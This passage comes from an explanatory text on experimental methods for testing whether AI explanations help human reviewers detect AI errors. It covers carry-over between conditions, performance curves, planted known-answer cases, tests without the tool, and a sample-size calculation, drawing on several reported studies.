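Truss and colleagues told their language model to mention any known accuracy improvements in its explanations, so its explanation of a circuit-board heatmap cited the accuracy gains from the Siemens factory experiment. Across all the charts, written explanations raised trust in the AI's predictions by 0.26 points. Some of that increase may have come from such accuracy claims. The experiment measured only opinions, so it can't show whether participants became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

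People can also like an AI's explanations while checking its recommendations less carefully. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that users welcomed explanations of recommended shift changes, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the recommendations. Eye tracking showed that users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to decide on.

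A better procedure is to choose the explanation by how many errors reviewers catch with it, then test it on new reviewers and new cases. Adding an arm with an explanation that was not selected for its appeal would show the effect of selecting for appeal. These changes require a larger experiment and a second group of participants.

### Separate groups and fresh starts

Assigning each reviewer to one version for the whole experiment prevents carry-over between versions. Researchers have often used this design to study explanations, and Jain and colleagues used it to compare types of assistance. But it needs far more participants, which ruled it out for the experiment with the three fraud analysts.

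Assigning participants to separate groups doesn't stop the people in each group from changing. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% by the later round. In that round, quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now significantly reduced accuracy. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker participants dropping out, but running only one round would have led to misleading advice about which assistance to use.

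When participants are scarce, researchers can have each participant use every version of the AI and try to limit how much one version affects responses to the next. Kayser and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each, using the AI's suggestion alone or with a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. They randomized the order of the four versions, required three-minute breaks between them, and repeatedly told participants that each version was a different AI.

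Breaks can reduce fatigue, and telling people they are working with a new AI may stop them from carrying over their opinion of the previous one. Neither will undo a general habit of skipping explanations. People also worked with each "new" AI for only 20 cases, so this repair for carry-over makes the novelty problem worse.

As another option, Ho and Min suggest randomizing people again before the second period. Some people then get the same version twice, and researchers can compare them with those who switched. This comparison provides direct evidence of carry-over, but the design spreads participants over four sequences instead of two.

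### Following performance over time

Instead of averaging over the experiment, researchers can model how the gain from an explanation changes with each case. A simple curve is

$$g(t) = g_{\infty} + (g_0 - g_{\infty})\,e^{-t/k}$$

where $g_0$ is the gain at the start, $g_{\infty}$ is the gain once reviewers have settled into a routine, and $k$ controls how quickly they get there. The order of the cases must be random, or harder cases near the end could look like a decline in reading.

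This analysis requires a lot of data. Spillner and colleagues argue that only cases where the AI disagrees with the person's first choice really test the content of an explanation, and these made up roughly 40% of their cases. The curve can't replace a long experiment either. In the earlier example, a curve that levels off at 1.8 points and one that keeps falling towards zero fit the first and third blocks equally well. Existing experiments on explanations have used simpler versions of this approach. Truss and colleagues included a term for the first or second pass, and Pesenti and colleagues varied the AI's accuracy between the two halves of a session.

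The most direct repair is to continue the experiment until reviewers' performance stops changing. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose letting analysts practice with each version, giving them a performance review, and measuring only the decisions they make afterwards. This would take weeks of professional time, during which people may leave and the company may update the model. The month-long study of chatbots and fake news ran long enough to observe some changes, but it did not vary the explanations.

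### Planted errors and unannounced failures

A company can measure error detection during ordinary work by occasionally inserting a case with a known answer. Epping and colleagues tested a version of this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. The platform mixes images with known answers into the unlabeled ones and gives people feedback on the known-answer images. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabeled images, but the researchers set their share among the known-answer images at either 20% or 50%. People missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabeled images when that share was 50%.

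This suggests that planted cases can keep reviewers alert, but planting too many changes the behavior they are meant to measure. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, planting an equal number of errors doubles the error rate reviewers see. To measure normal performance, a company has to keep planted errors rare, make them look like real cases, and delay feedback. It must also make sure a decision on a planted case never affects a real customer or patient. Epping and colleagues did not test explanations, so it is still unknown whether explanations help reviewers catch rare planted errors over a long period.

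Researchers can test whether reviewers notice when a tool starts to fail by changing its reliability without telling them. The heart-sound experiment did this with physicians but did not compare explanations. Pesenti and colleagues came closer to that comparison by changing how often the explanations themselves were correct. All their groups saw the same photographs, so harder images could not account for differences between the groups. The drawbacks of this design are that participants must not know about the change, that they may be suspicious in later experiments, and that researchers can't deliberately make an AI fail on patients who need a diagnosis.

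### Taking the tool away

A test block without the tool measures what reviewers have learned or forgotten. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) separates AI's role as a trainer from its role as a tool by giving some people help only while they learn to diagnose cancer and others help only when they are tested. People who trained with AI and then worked alone found 74.7% of the positive cases, compared with 70.6% for those who got AI help only during the test. The difference was barely significant. The help came from AI predictions, so the study doesn't show what explanations add.

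Researchers have also used this repair with explanations. Spitzer and colleagues, for example, had people classify buildings on their own after using an AI. At work, reviewers may resist giving up the tool, as METR's developers did, and mistakes made without it can harm people. Testing reviewers on old cases with known outcomes avoids that harm.

One trial can combine several of these repairs. Suppose 60 case handlers each check 200 benefit decisions a week, and the AI that prepares the decisions is wrong 2% of the time. Half of the handlers see the AI's decisions with explanations, and half see only the decisions. For 12 weeks, each handler also gets two planted errors a week, which raises the error rate only from 2% to about 3%. At the end, all the handlers judge a set of old cases without the AI.

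This gives 720 judgments of planted errors per group. If judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as 130 independent judgments. That is more than enough to detect a fall in error detection from 50% to 20%, but detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would require about 385 independent judgments, which means about 180 handlers. Comparing the first month with the last would require even more.
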